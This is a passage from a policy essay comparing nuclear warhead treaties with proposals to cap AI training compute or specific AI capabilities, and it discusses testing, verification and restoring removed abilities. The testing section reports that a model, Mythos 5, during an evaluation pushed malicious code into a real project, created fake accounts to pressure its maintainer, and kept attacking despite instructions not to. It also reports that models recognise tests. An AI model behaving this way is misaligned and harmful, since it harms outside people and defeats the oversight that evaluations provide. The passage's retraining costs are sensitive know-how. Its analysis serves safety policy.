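| American submarine missiles | about 1,000 | 400–500, in theory 800–900 | many months |
| Russian ICBMs | about 892 | 200–400 | several years |
| Russian submarine missiles | about 704 | 200–300 | months |

The lower figure for American submarines allows for the navy's wish to keep some missiles lightly loaded so that a president could order a small strike. The estimate of "several years" for Russian ICBMs is far longer than the few weeks that crew time alone would suggest. It is believable because the American air force took four years to convert its last few dozen Minuteman IIIs, though it was in no hurry. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began to add warheads. For ICBMs,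 these estimates give her warning little support.

The Russian numbers are much less certain than the American ones. The same research group put the possible addition to Russia's ICBMs at about 400 warheads in February and published figures that imply about 200 in March. Analysts used to infer the numbers from the totals Russia declared under New START, but Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The State Department judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024 and could not say whether it had complied throughout the year. Kristensen and colleagues infer the reduced load on the SS-18s partly from the limit itself, so their estimate cannot prove that Russia kept to it.

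The Air Force has not publicly settled how many warheads the Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman III from the early 2030s, will carry. The stated plan has been one W87-1 warhead per missile, but when reporters asked in February 2026, a programme official declined to give a number. In October the Federation of American Scientists compared the first photograph of a fully assembled Sentinel with a 2020 Air Force mock-up that shows two RVs, and concluded that two might be the maximum. If so, 400 Sentinels could carry 800 warheads, the same as today's Minutemen.

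On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for the three countries' first leaders' summit on nuclear weapons. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement set no limits on arsenals and laid out no steps towards any, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable for negotiations, according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may or may not signal a change of policy.

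### Treaty rules, cost or strategy

Strategy best explains why the United States removed the last extra warheads from its ICBMs. No treaty required it, removing them did little to meet New START's limit, and the government said it wanted to reduce incentives for a first strike. The months since New START expired in February 2026 offer a weak test of this explanation. If the treaty's limit had been the only reason to keep Minuteman III at one warhead, the air force should now want to add more. In October the Federation of American Scientists still described every deployed missile as carrying one. But ten months is a short time for such a decision, and the United States also knows that Russia has made its own restraint depend on American numbers.

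The American choice also sacrificed little, because most of the country's missile warheads were at sea. That may change as the land-based missiles age. In 2023 a commission appointed by congressional leaders of both parties suggested moving warheads from worn-out Minutemen to the remaining ones, to keep the number on land constant. Sentinel is running late, and a shortage of missiles could bring MIRVs back to American silos even if views in Washington about stability stay the same.

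For Russia, cost, strategy and treaty rules all favoured several warheads per missile. Putting its 892 ICBM warheads on single-warhead missiles would take 568 more missiles, and at Kozelsk, one of its silo bases, it has loaded only about two new ones a year. A force of 892 ICBMs would also have broken New START's ceiling of 700. Kristensen and colleagues cite two strategic motives, Moscow's wish for parity with the United States and its long-held fear that American missile defences could one day weaken its retaliation. Either that fear or the cost of more missiles might have been enough on its own to lead a country to build the multiple-warhead RS-24.

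The effect of New START's total on Russian missiles is easier to see. Russia had 1,549 warheads under a limit of 1,550, so the limit probably held the number down. Whether Russia now restores the SS-18's full load would be a good test, but outsiders may not be able to tell without inspections, and the missile is near the end of its life. This evidence doesn't show how Russia would have behaved under a ban on MIRVed ICBMs, because neither country has ever had to obey one.

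## Whether a specific AI capability could be capped in place of training scale

Most proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit the computing power used to train a model. That is a quantitative limit, like SALT II's ceilings on launchers. A capability cap would be qualitative, closer to START II's ban on MIRVed ICBMs. A developer could train a model of any size, as long as the model could not do a specified dangerous task.

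### What a compute cap counts

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output. In pre-training, a computer runs the model on trillions of word fragments, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In post-training, developers train the model to do particular tasks better, often by letting it attempt them and reinforcing whatever led to success.

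Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. As a rule of thumb, each fragment costs about six operations for every weight the model uses on it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about three times the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose for new models. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to stop companies from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, which they think could end in human extinction. Their draft treaty, with the United States and China in charge, would work as follows:

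- **Above 10^24 operations:** no training.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24:** training only with advance notice, approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors.
- **Below 10^22:** no restrictions.
- **Post-training above 10^23:** also banned, mainly to stop large improvements to models that already exist.

Compute is practical to police because it needs specialised chips. Sixteen H100s, a standard AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The draft therefore requires every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues add that a numerical limit prevents arguments about wording, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

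They also say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Waiting until after training is risky. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The best argument for capping compute is that a limit taking effect before training doesn't require anyone to find and destroy a finished model.

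But compute becomes a worse proxy for ability every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only 10^24 after 25 months at the low end, or after less than seven months at the high end. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, which makes their agreement far more intrusive than limits on operations alone would be.

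There is little agreement on the right number either. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25, a factor of 10,000.

### The case for limiting one property

The limits on warheads per missile are a good argument for capping an AI capability directly. Suppose two countries each have 100 silo-based missiles with ten warheads apiece, and agree to cut their warheads by 90 per cent. If each scraps 90 missiles, it keeps ten missiles carrying 100 warheads in total, and an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo still destroys 4.75 warheads for every one it uses. That ratio stays the same however many missiles they scrap, short of all of them. If each country instead keeps all its missiles and removes nine warheads from each, it also ends up with 100 warheads, but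 the attacker destroys only 0.475 warheads for every one it uses.

A limit on totals can push a country towards the more dangerous weapon, as the START negotiator Linton Brooks warned about Russia's cheap ten-warhead missiles. A compute cap might have a similar effect, because a company limited to 10^24 operations would presumably use them to train its most profitable skills. Programming is likely to be one of those skills, and it overlaps heavily with hacking.

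A compute cap would also sacrifice more of AI's benefits than a cap on a specific capability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, and they allow exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. A cap on help with biological weapons would not need an exception for self-driving cars. If a few abilities account for most of the danger, limiting only those should sacrifice far fewer benefits than limiting everything.

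Misuse of AI by criminals or hostile states plausibly depends on a few skills. Scher and colleagues, however, are mainly worried about an AI that escapes human control, and they define the system they fear by its ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. That would require planning, persuasion, engineering and many other skills, so there may be no single capability to remove. The argument from warheads is therefore much weaker for someone who shares their main worry.

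### Five conditions from the treaty record

The history of warhead limits suggests five conditions that make a limit on one property easier to agree and to keep:

1. The parties agree that the property is dangerous. Bush and Yeltsin did agree in 1992 about MIRVed ICBMs, although some members of the Duma never accepted it.
2. The property can be separated from useful functions. A Minuteman III with one warhead still deters an attack, but it is worse at getting through missile defences, which is what Russia wanted MIRVs for.
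3. The property shows in tests, as SALT II's freeze required.
4. Restoring the property is slow. Russia would have needed far longer to bring back a destroyed SS-18 than to reload an SS-19.
5. The burdens are roughly equal. START II failed this condition, and the attempts to make up for it delayed the treaty for years.

No treaty met all five, and the record covers one weapon and, in practice, two countries, so these are not strict requirements. They still help in comparing candidates. The table gives a rough judgement for three abilities that often come up in proposals for AI rules.

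| | Exploiting software flaws | Help with biological weapons | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to be dangerous | Mostly | Yes | Disputed |
| Separable from useful work | Poorly | Partly | Hardly |
| Visible in tests | Fairly well | Partly | Partly |
| Slow to restore | No, if weights are public | No, if weights are public | No, if weights are public |
| Equal burdens | No | Nearly | No |

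The fourth row has the same entry in every column because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and this may restore a missing skill much faster than a country could replace a missing missile.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Governments are moving towards agreement that this ability is dangerous. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of export controls with 40 new technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would also ban exports of AI models trained on core Chinese data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), so part of its purpose is to protect Chinese secrets. An export ban also would not commit China to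 giving up the technology itself.

The same draft shows how hard it is to separate the ability from useful work. It would ban exports of malware generation but only restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, perhaps because defenders need those tools too. A programmer and an attacker both have to find a flaw before they can do anything with it. Their work differs only after that, when the programmer writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in.

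The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate them when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release publicly. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. The scores below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

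| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. This is probably because a model that gets better at writing code, using tools and finishing long tasks also gets better at hacking, even if it never sees another example of an attack. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training across hundreds of fields, and reports gains in every one.

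Moonshot's method may have been weaker than it needed to be. If the company filtered only the new training data, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks, and filtering from the beginning might have worked better. The cuts also seem to have made the model only slightly less useful for ordinary work. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, though a comparison with the uncut version would be better evidence.

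Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to SALT II's freeze than to START II's ban, because it accepts existing capabilities and tries only to avoid exceeding them. On Moonshot's test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But SALT II fixed its limits on a date, while Moonshot's limit rises whenever another developer releases a better model.

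Exploit development is easier to test for than the other two candidates, because an exploit either works or doesn't. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes tested K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether the model can develop a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

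The burden would also be unequal. On those scores, a common ceiling of 50 per cent would have lowered the average American model's score by 26 points and left K3's unchanged. A freeze at each country's existing level would have preserved a 44-point American lead. Chinese negotiators could object to that, just as American critics of SALT II objected to the SS-18's ten warheads.

A ban would have been easier to negotiate earlier. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one difficult hacking test at the end of 2025. Closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, then began to score above zero, and open models are following quickly. A limit set at the end of 2025 would not have required anyone to give up an ability they already had. American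 and Soviet negotiators missed a similar opportunity with MIRVs.

### Help with biological weapons

Agreement is strongest on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, and no government openly claims a right to them. But agreement alone was not enough. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining it.

The ability to make a virus more contagious looks easier to separate from useful abilities than hacking does. Most people who use AI for programming, translation or teaching would never notice if a model lacked it. Vaccine researchers might notice, and they would bear most of the burden, but a government could give them supervised access to a model that others cannot use. No country's software industry depends on this knowledge, so the burden would be nearly equal across countries.

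The main weakness of such a cap is testing. A tester can run an exploit against a copy of a program, but will not build a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. A cap based on such tests would therefore stop some harmless models. That may be acceptable for this ability, because the possible harm is so large and the useful knowledge lost is fairly narrow.

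Of the three candidates, help with biological weapons therefore comes closest to meeting the conditions.

### Automating AI research

An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers may be harmless in itself, but it could design more capable successors faster than anyone can check them. Barnett thinks this danger is less obvious than the danger from a system that could do direct harm, while the incentive to build one that automates AI research is especially strong. American officials in the 1960s were in a similar position with MIRVs.

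A developer would probably struggle to remove only a model's ability to do AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics, running experiments and interpreting the results. Customers pay for all of these. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial part of their code. A model that could not help with AI research would probably be a poor programmer too. A cap would also burden the leading companies most, because they have the most research to automate.

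Tests can measure how well a model completes sample research tasks, but they only indirectly indicate how much thousands of copies would speed up a laboratory over several months.

Automated AI research is the ability least suited to a capability cap. A compute cap suits it better if governments impose it early enough. Automated research would also do the most to undermine a compute cap, because it could find more efficient training methods, and each improvement would let developers do more with the same number of operations. Barnett adds that governments could track human researchers, because relatively few people can advance the field, but that restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI did the work.

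### Compute first, tests afterwards

Many proposals combine the two approaches. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would use a compute threshold to select models for close oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the company's security and management, and a network of government institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Even Scher and colleagues' draft would let inspectors halt a permitted training run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

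This division of labour makes sense for the same reason as START I's division between satellites and inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. It is feasible to test that many models thoroughly, but not every model that anyone trains.

Existing law relies on training compute for the first step. Scholefield and colleagues list the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and two American measures that used 10^26, an executive order by President Biden and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Under the European act, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" unless the developer can show otherwise. California's later law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

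The newest American bills put more weight on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three were before Congress in early December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes further than the others in requiring developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also scaled a company's duties to its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). China's export list is the clearest example of a rule that names a capability, though it covers only exports and is still a draft.

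The weakness of the combination is that nobody tests a model that stays below the threshold. K3 turned computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Moonshot's previous generation, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. With an improvement of that size, a model that once needed 2 × 10^25 operations would need 0.8 × 10^25, so it would fall below the European threshold with the same abilities. A threshold that counted only pre-training would also have treated K3 and K3.1 Pro as the same model, although post-training raised K3.1 Pro's hacking score from 33 to 81 per cent. Regulators can reduce both problems by lowering the threshold regularly and counting all training, but they would then have to test more models.

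### Whether AI suits caps at all

Some people would reject both kinds of cap because they see AI as a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. Only governments own ICBMs, and removing warheads from them doesn't disrupt hospitals or schools. An AI model can serve millions of people for purposes its developer never thought of. A capability cap has to name the dangerous abilities in advance, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee them all. Even the basic terms are hard to define. Scher and colleagues worry that their definition of AI might cover spellcheckers, and they admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. On this view, governments should regulate what people do with AI. They could prosecute hackers, screen orders for synthetic DNA and make companies pay for the harm their products cause.

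The objection is persuasive against broad caps, such as one on AI research, which would restrict much of what makes the models useful, but it is weaker against narrow caps. Chemistry is a general technology too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has not shut down the chemical industry. Governments have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under that convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Rules on use also work best when somebody can still intervene. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and a court can only address the damage after it happens.

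### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Engineers choose how many warheads a missile carries. If they build a bus for ten reentry vehicles, improving the missile's guidance does not add an eleventh. Developers do not choose how good a model will be at hacking in the same way. The ability emerges in training along with others and overlaps with them, so a developer can try to reduce it, as Moonshot did, and still end up with far more of it than before. Hacking ability also comes in degrees, while warheads come in whole numbers. START II's limit of one warhead left little to argue about, but a limit on a test score depends on the test, the time allowed and the tools the model may use.

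In some ways compute is more like throw-weight than a count of launchers. It limits roughly how much ability a developer can produce but not how the developer divides it among skills, just as an SS-18 could lift a few heavy warheads or many light ones. Unlike a missile's throw-weight, which stays the same while the missile is in service, the ability that a given amount of compute can produce keeps growing.

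Negotiators also had a formula, the exchange ratio, that linked the number of warheads per missile to the danger. Its inputs were uncertain, but everyone could see why one warhead per missile was safer than ten. No comparable formula links a model's score on a hacking test to the damage hackers will do. If a treaty had set the limit at 85 per cent on Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro would have passed and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would have narrowly failed, but neither government could have said how much the limit improved safety.

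## Measuring a capped AI capability and keeping it from being restored

If two governments agreed on a maximum score for a dangerous skill, they would still have to find out whether a model was within the limit, decide which other models the result covered, and stop anyone from restoring the skill. The missile treaties had rules for all three problems. They counted a new type of missile as carrying the most RVs it had carried in a flight test, defined how much a missile could change before it became a new type, and made it harder to put warheads back on a missile.

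### Counting a model at its best result

Applied to AI, the flight-test rule would count a model at the strongest result any tester had obtained with it. If one laboratory gets a model to solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another gets it to solve 60 per cent, the model would be counted at 60 per cent. Averaging the two results would make little sense, because an attacker will use whichever method works best.

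If a missile has never been tested with 14 warheads, that is good evidence that nobody can use it with 14. But an AI model can finish training with an ability in its weights that nobody has seen, and a customer may be the first to discover it, months after release. A missile also has to work nearly every time, while someone breaking into a computer can keep trying. If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at a task, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success.

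A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the tester did not bring it out. Results vary with the instructions, tools, time and reference material the model is given. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from the American AI company Anthropic, gives most scores at the highest effort setting and marks those obtained with safeguards switched off. On one hacking benchmark, each company's score comes from different tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models that knew little about dangerous biology, yet the same models answered well when given the relevant passage.

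High scores can also overstate capability. On the multiple-choice biology benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. A rule that takes the highest result would keep every such error, so the parties would also need a way to throw out a flawed test.

Models can also recognise tests. In a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, the British government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring test result is hard to interpret.

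The most detailed evidence on this comes from an accident. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation with no internet connection. They added to the model's working notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

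With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being evaluated. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often.

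The experiment measured conduct, so it does not show that any model deliberately did badly on a test of ability. But it gives a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself, and a model that changes its conduct during a test might change its performance too. American analysts did not have this problem when they tracked an SS-18 by radar, because the tracking did not affect how the missile flew.

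Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model recognised that it was in a simulation. Similarly, the flight-test rule counts a strong result as showing a capability, though a weak result is only limited evidence that the capability is absent. Testers can make weak results more informative by working in several independent teams, reading the model's full reasoning and training the model further on the task, but they cannot prove that no better method would produce a stronger result.

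Thorough testing is also dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, to see what the models could do, the institute had tested them with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring, though a model may find a sealed environment easier to recognise as a test. Developers can also decline to take part, so a treaty would have to make testing compulsory. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped this step.

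### When a changed model becomes a new one

SALT II treated an ICBM as a new type if its size or weight differed by more than 5 per cent. This was sensible because a missile's size limits what it can lift. The nearest AI counterpart would be a change of more than 5 per cent in training compute.

An experiment by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, shows what such a rule would miss. They trained models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. The largest had about 3 billion weights and learned from about 315 billion fragments of protein sequence. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

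6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

Five per cent of this is about 2.8 × 10^20 operations. Retraining the model on the missing proteins took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or 0.4 per cent of the original total, and restored its lost performance. A developer could have restored the ability nearly 12 times before the result counted as a new model under the rule, and the number of weights would not have changed.

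This is a loophole if a new version inherits an earlier version's pass, because a developer can then submit a filtered model, get approval and restore the ability afterwards. If versions instead inherit the highest score in the family, the first retrained copy to show the ability raises the score of all the others, including those that lack it. SALT II took this stricter approach, counting every missile of a type as MIRVed once one had flown with MIRVs. For AI, the safest combination would be to let high scores carry over and to test every new version before it passes. That would require a great deal of testing, since Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, and anyone with a model's weights can make another version in an afternoon.

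The parties could apply the 5 per cent rule to test scores instead. On a hacking benchmark called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports scores of 61.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The threshold for a new type would have been 64.8 per cent, which Mythos 5.2 clearly exceeds. This rule would measure the capped capability itself. But nobody would know whether a version was a new type until they had tested it, and for a model that scores 10 per cent, the margin would be only half a percentage point, so chance alone could push a score past it.

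Developers also combine models. At its launch in June, Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That combination made the product safer, but two models that each stay under a cap might exceed it together, for instance if one plans an attack and the other writes the code. Inspectors could test a product as customers receive it, but not every combination customers might assemble, since even 20 models make 190 possible pairs.

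### What it costs to restore an ability

START I's rule on destroying platforms made it slower and more expensive to put warheads back. AI developers have four main ways to hold back a capability, and these also differ widely in how hard they are to undo. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Access limits put filters around the model or restrict who may use it. Removal after training is meant to erase or scramble what the model has learned, while data filtering keeps the knowledge out of the training data.

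The table combines measurements from O'Brien and colleagues and from Maiwald and colleagues. A retraining step is one small adjustment of the weights.

| Method | Is the ability still in the weights? | Work needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | A few hundred steps at most, sometimes only a well-chosen prompt |
| Access limits | Yes | None for anyone who holds the weights |
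| Later removal | Largely | Several hundred steps or fewer |
| Data filtering | Mostly not | Up to 10,000 steps, for less than $100 |

The figure of 10,000 steps comes from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues at Oxford, UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, software first searched the training documents for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

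The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, and no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. The researchers then retrained them on 305 million word fragments of the missing subject matter. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models that had the knowledge removed after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no biology in it, undid the later removal but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

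That is a large improvement on the other methods, but restoring the capability is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it. In their experiment, restoring the largest protein model cost between $47 and $79, and restoring one with 650 million weights cost about $15. They suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it stayed at 0.4 per cent of training compute, a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $130,000 to restore at the same prices, which would deter many criminals but no government. This figure is rough because the share rose with model size in the experiment. The researchers also measured predictions about viral proteins, which are only a proxy for the ability to do harm.

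Russia would have had to reload its SS-19s one at a time, whereas someone who restores an AI model only has to do it once and can then copy the file. A compute cap would not catch the restoration either. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at 10^22 operations, about 400 times what the protein model needed. The largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, could have done that computation in little more than an hour.

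Several methods would make a removed capability harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining training-data filtering with later removal resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone, though no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with reference material. Maiwald and colleagues describe concentrating the dangerous knowledge in one part of the weights during training, so that the developer can cut that part out before release. This produces two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. This is the closest AI equivalent of START I's replaced platform, but the developer still has the complete model, and others could presumably retrain the reduced one.

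Governments could also restrict the training data. The protein models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families, so withholding data on a particular family should help. However, most protein data is already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering data slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and notes that undoing the filtering has historically taken time and skill. AI agents may soon supply the skill. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can reconstruct tools that developers have withheld. If they can, limits on access would be less effective too.

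### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, show how an access limit works in practice. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a technical report on the previous generation, Anthropic also called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

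The arrangement preserves most of the benefits. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards activated. But Fable's weights also contain the hacking ability behind Mythos's 76.3 per cent score, so Fable is like a missile that carries all its warheads but has a lock on some of them.

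The value of the lock depends on whom the cap is meant to restrain. It helps a lot against misuse by the public, because only Anthropic holds the weights and a criminal who wants help from Fable has to get past the filters. In a treaty between states, it should count for almost nothing. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government, so a rival could hardly treat the United States as lacking the ability. Under the strict type rule, Fable and Mythos 5 would both count at 76.3.

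Safeguards of this kind can also change without notice. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to 542 biology prompts over time. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent. Researchers will have welcomed both changes, and neither is evidence that the models gave more help with weapons. But the findings of an inspector who checked the safeguards at launch would soon have been out of date.

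### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors under a compute cap mainly need to know where the chips are and what they are used for, which is already intrusive. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first, and they admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to open military data centres, and that if nobody trusts the monitoring equipment, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that they are off. Still, an inspector can verify that a cluster did no forbidden training without learning what knowledge any model contains.

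A capability cap requires a closer look at the models themselves:

| | Compute cap | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Location and use of chips | What each model can do, and whether it is the one in service |
| Access they need | Data centres, chip sales, power records | The model without safeguards, its reasoning, perhaps its training data |
| Secrets at risk | Military sites, the nature of the work | Weights, training methods, the tests |
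| When they must return | Continuous monitoring | After every significant change |

Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' complete reasoning and ran them with the filters against hacking turned off. A company may give a friendly government's institute this access. An inspector from a rival country with the same access could learn how the model solves problems, and one who obtained the weights would have the entire product. The tests are also sensitive, because a developer who knows the tasks can train a model to pass, and a realistic test of weapons knowledge may contain some of that knowledge.

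START I let the host cover its RVs as long as inspectors could still count them. Something similar might work for AI if inspectors sent tasks into a sealed facility and received only the scores. To confirm that the tested model was the one in service, both sides could compare a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights that changes if any weight does. But a fingerprint cannot show that no second model is running elsewhere, and a score without the reasoning behind it is unreliable evidence if the model is aware of being tested. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic compromised by letting a few people on each side read the full records and a larger group read redacted ones. Both organizations wanted the investigation to succeed, but treaty partners may not share that aim.

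None of these measures can control openly released weights. American inspectors would have confirmed the destruction of SS-18s by watching Russian workers cut them up, but no one can confirm that every copy of a file has been deleted. Barnett notes that ordinary training already spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The authorities might stop weights from spreading further if a developer has shared them with only a few partners, but that is practically impossible after a public release.

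Developers sometimes justify releasing weights by pointing to filtered training data, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). But the filtering is fixed once a model is released, while retraining gets cheaper. If the cost of retraining fell threefold a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites for training in general, the hypothetical $130,000 would be less than $15,000 after two years.

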